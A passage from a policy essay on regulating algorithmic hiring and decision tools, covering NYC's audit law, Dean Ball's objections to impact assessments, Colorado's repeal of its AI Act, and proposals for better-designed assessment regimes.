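The audits that employers did publish looked suspiciously good. American regulators often use a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7, which is a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fail the rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

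The penalties give employers a reason not to publish their audits. The city's law doesn't forbid a biased tool, but a published audit with a ratio of 0.7 could help someone win a discrimination case in federal court. Such a case could cost an employer more than the city's fines, which add up to at most $547,500 a year, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client that withholding the audit was the smaller risk.

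The city was also unlikely to notice violations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the New York State Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. Enforcement relied on complaints, but when the state auditors called the city's helpline to report a hiring tool, 75% of their test calls never reached the right department.

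Some of these problems can be fixed. *Null Compliance* recommends covering any tool that reduces an applicant to a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer claims to give it. The city could also set a minimum ratio and require employers to file audits in one public register, which would at least make missing audits easy to see. The comptroller's findings suggest that a better-drafted law won't help much unless someone competent reads what employers file.

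The law did make some employers more cautious. One told the researchers that it had stopped using AI hiring tools for New York jobs, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported similar caution. The researchers saw this pause as possibly the law's most useful result, because it made employers ask whether they needed the software. The policy writer Dean Ball regards such caution as the main harm.

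### Ball's case against assessment

In *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Ball argues that the word "impact" already suggests damage, and that since the 1970s American environmental law has treated construction projects as "presumed guilty" until their backers prove otherwise. This made it harder to build things. He thinks algorithmic assessments carry over this presumption by assuming that software discriminates more than the people it replaces. In his view, the only coherent test is to ask "as opposed to what?" and compare the algorithm with human decisions.

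*Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI* doesn't reject assessment for every system. It considers a bank that trains a model on its old loan records. Those records may reflect decades of discrimination, and the bank is already spending heavily on the project, so the paper calls the logic of a law that makes the bank stop and check "by no means wholly unsound".

He objects to applying the same rule to general-purpose models. He imagines a dentist who asks one to help with invoices. Within a minute it has automated the practice's paperwork, predicted which patients will need treatment and proposed new prices that could raise revenue by 11–14%. Because the new prices could affect some groups of patients more than others, the dentist would probably need to write an impact assessment. The assessment has to describe the model's purpose and intended uses before the dentist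 uses it, but the dentist can only learn what the model is good for by using it.

Ball predicts that larger companies would respond by putting a central committee in charge of AI, forbidding employees to experiment and monitoring their computers to enforce the ban. Once the committee had approved a plan, nobody would want to change it, because that would mean starting the paperwork again. The economy would get less benefit from AI, because people often discover good uses for a general technology by trying things.

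Ball (2025), in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, adds that the benefits are too small to justify the cost. He cites a Washington Post survey of police departments that found eight false arrests due to face recognition, and points out that existing civil rights law can deal with discrimination after it occurs. For the cost, he uses a Centre for European Policy Studies estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could add as much as 17% to a company's AI spending, with 5–15% more typical.

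The centre clarified in 2021 that the 17% figure was an upper limit for high-risk systems whose makers had none of the required procedures in place. A firm that already tests its hiring software would pay less, and one that uses AI only to write invoices would pay nothing. The eight arrests are a minimum, since a suspect may never learn that software was involved. Ball says he knows of no study comparing false arrests with and without AI.

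### Colorado changes its mind

Ball's side has largely won in Colorado. In 2024 the state passed a law that would have required companies to assess the impact of AI they used for important decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. The governor signed it but complained that it was too complex. A task force then spent months trying to define when AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision, but its members remained in "firm disagreement", according to its report.

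Colorado's attorney general suggested in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (Weiser, 2025) that companies using AI might only have to disclose it, without writing "costly" assessments. He also wanted to exempt young companies with no more than $5 million in revenue and $10 million in capital from any of developers' remaining assessment duties.

In May 2026, legislators went further and repealed the requirements for assessments and risk management programmes, along with the duty to take care to avoid discrimination, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Critics had said the original law would stifle innovation, and it was repealed before it could take effect, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

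The replacement law applies from January 2027 and mostly governs what happens after a decision. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a company must explain the software's role within 30 days of an adverse decision. The person affected can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. These rights help someone whose loan application listed the wrong income, but they are much less useful when the data was correct and the model treated the applicant unfairly, because no single applicant can see a pattern across many decisions.

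Since Colorado never enforced the original law, it supplies no evidence about what assessments would have cost or prevented.

### What the objection leaves standing

The complaint about presumed guilt is partly right, because a licence puts the burden on the applicant, as its supporters intend. But screening alone involves little presumption of guilt. Roughly 95% of American environmental reviews, for example, end with a categorical exclusion. A good comparison with the no-action alternative would answer Ball's question, "as opposed to what?" Someone has to collect figures for the human process before anyone can say that the software is better.

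Existing discrimination law also depends on those figures. An American employer can often defend a biased tool by showing that it served a business need and that no less discriminatory option was available. Selbst points out that this defense depends on which models the employer tested and why it rejected the others. Currently, nobody has to run those tests or record the results. Without a duty to keep records beforehand, the lawsuits that Ball relies on are hard to win.

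A narrow trigger deals with most of the dentist's problem. Using a model to write invoices would need no assessment, though using it to set a different price for each patient might. Because that is a specific use, the company that sells dental software could assess it once for thousands of practices. The law could also allow a short trial in which the model suggests prices but the dentist doesn't charge them, so that the dentist can learn what the model does before describing it.

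For frontier models, the trigger can cover a few developers and exclude their customers. Illinois moved toward this with a 2026 law that requires large AI developers to disclose risks and undergo independent audits, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). Ball would exempt these models from impact assessment altogether. An exemption makes sense for a checklist about discrimination in every conceivable use, but testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't require listing its uses.

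Deadlines would limit the damage from delay. The American limit for a full environmental statement is two years, which is far too long for a frontier model. A few weeks for screening and a few months for a full assessment would be more sensible.

Independent assessors are a good solution only if the developer doesn't choose them. Selbst doubts that a market of private assessors would help much, because they would depend on the industry for work and would want a reputation for being friendly to it. New York's auditors did find bias, but their clients kept the results to themselves. The Gujarat experiment suggests a better arrangement, in which developers pay into a fund, the authority assigns the assessor and sets the fee, and someone rechecks a sample of the results. The assessor should report directly to the authority so that a client can't withhold an unfavourable audit. The European Law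 Institute's expert board and the verification organisations in the American bills could both work this way.

Assigning assessors at random is harder when only a few teams can test a frontier model properly, and some of their members may have worked for the developer or hope to work there. Government evaluators have the same problem to a lesser degree.

Ball still has a strong point about ordinary businesses that use general-purpose AI. Employers can avoid a law that covers only tools with a decisive influence, as they did in New York, but a law that covers anything that might influence a decision would again require the dentist to write an assessment. Covering every tool that scores or ranks people is probably the best compromise, but any recruiter can ask a general chatbot to rank 50 CVs, and no regulator could check every such use. For these uses, a duty to assess before every deployment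 looks unenforceable, and rights to an explanation and a human review may be the most that a law can deliver.

His prediction about slower adoption is plausible but untested. A state could test it by starting the duty a year earlier for a random half of medium-sized employers. It could compare how many employers in each half used hiring software, how long employers took to fill jobs, and how differently the software treated pairs of applications that were identical except for the name.
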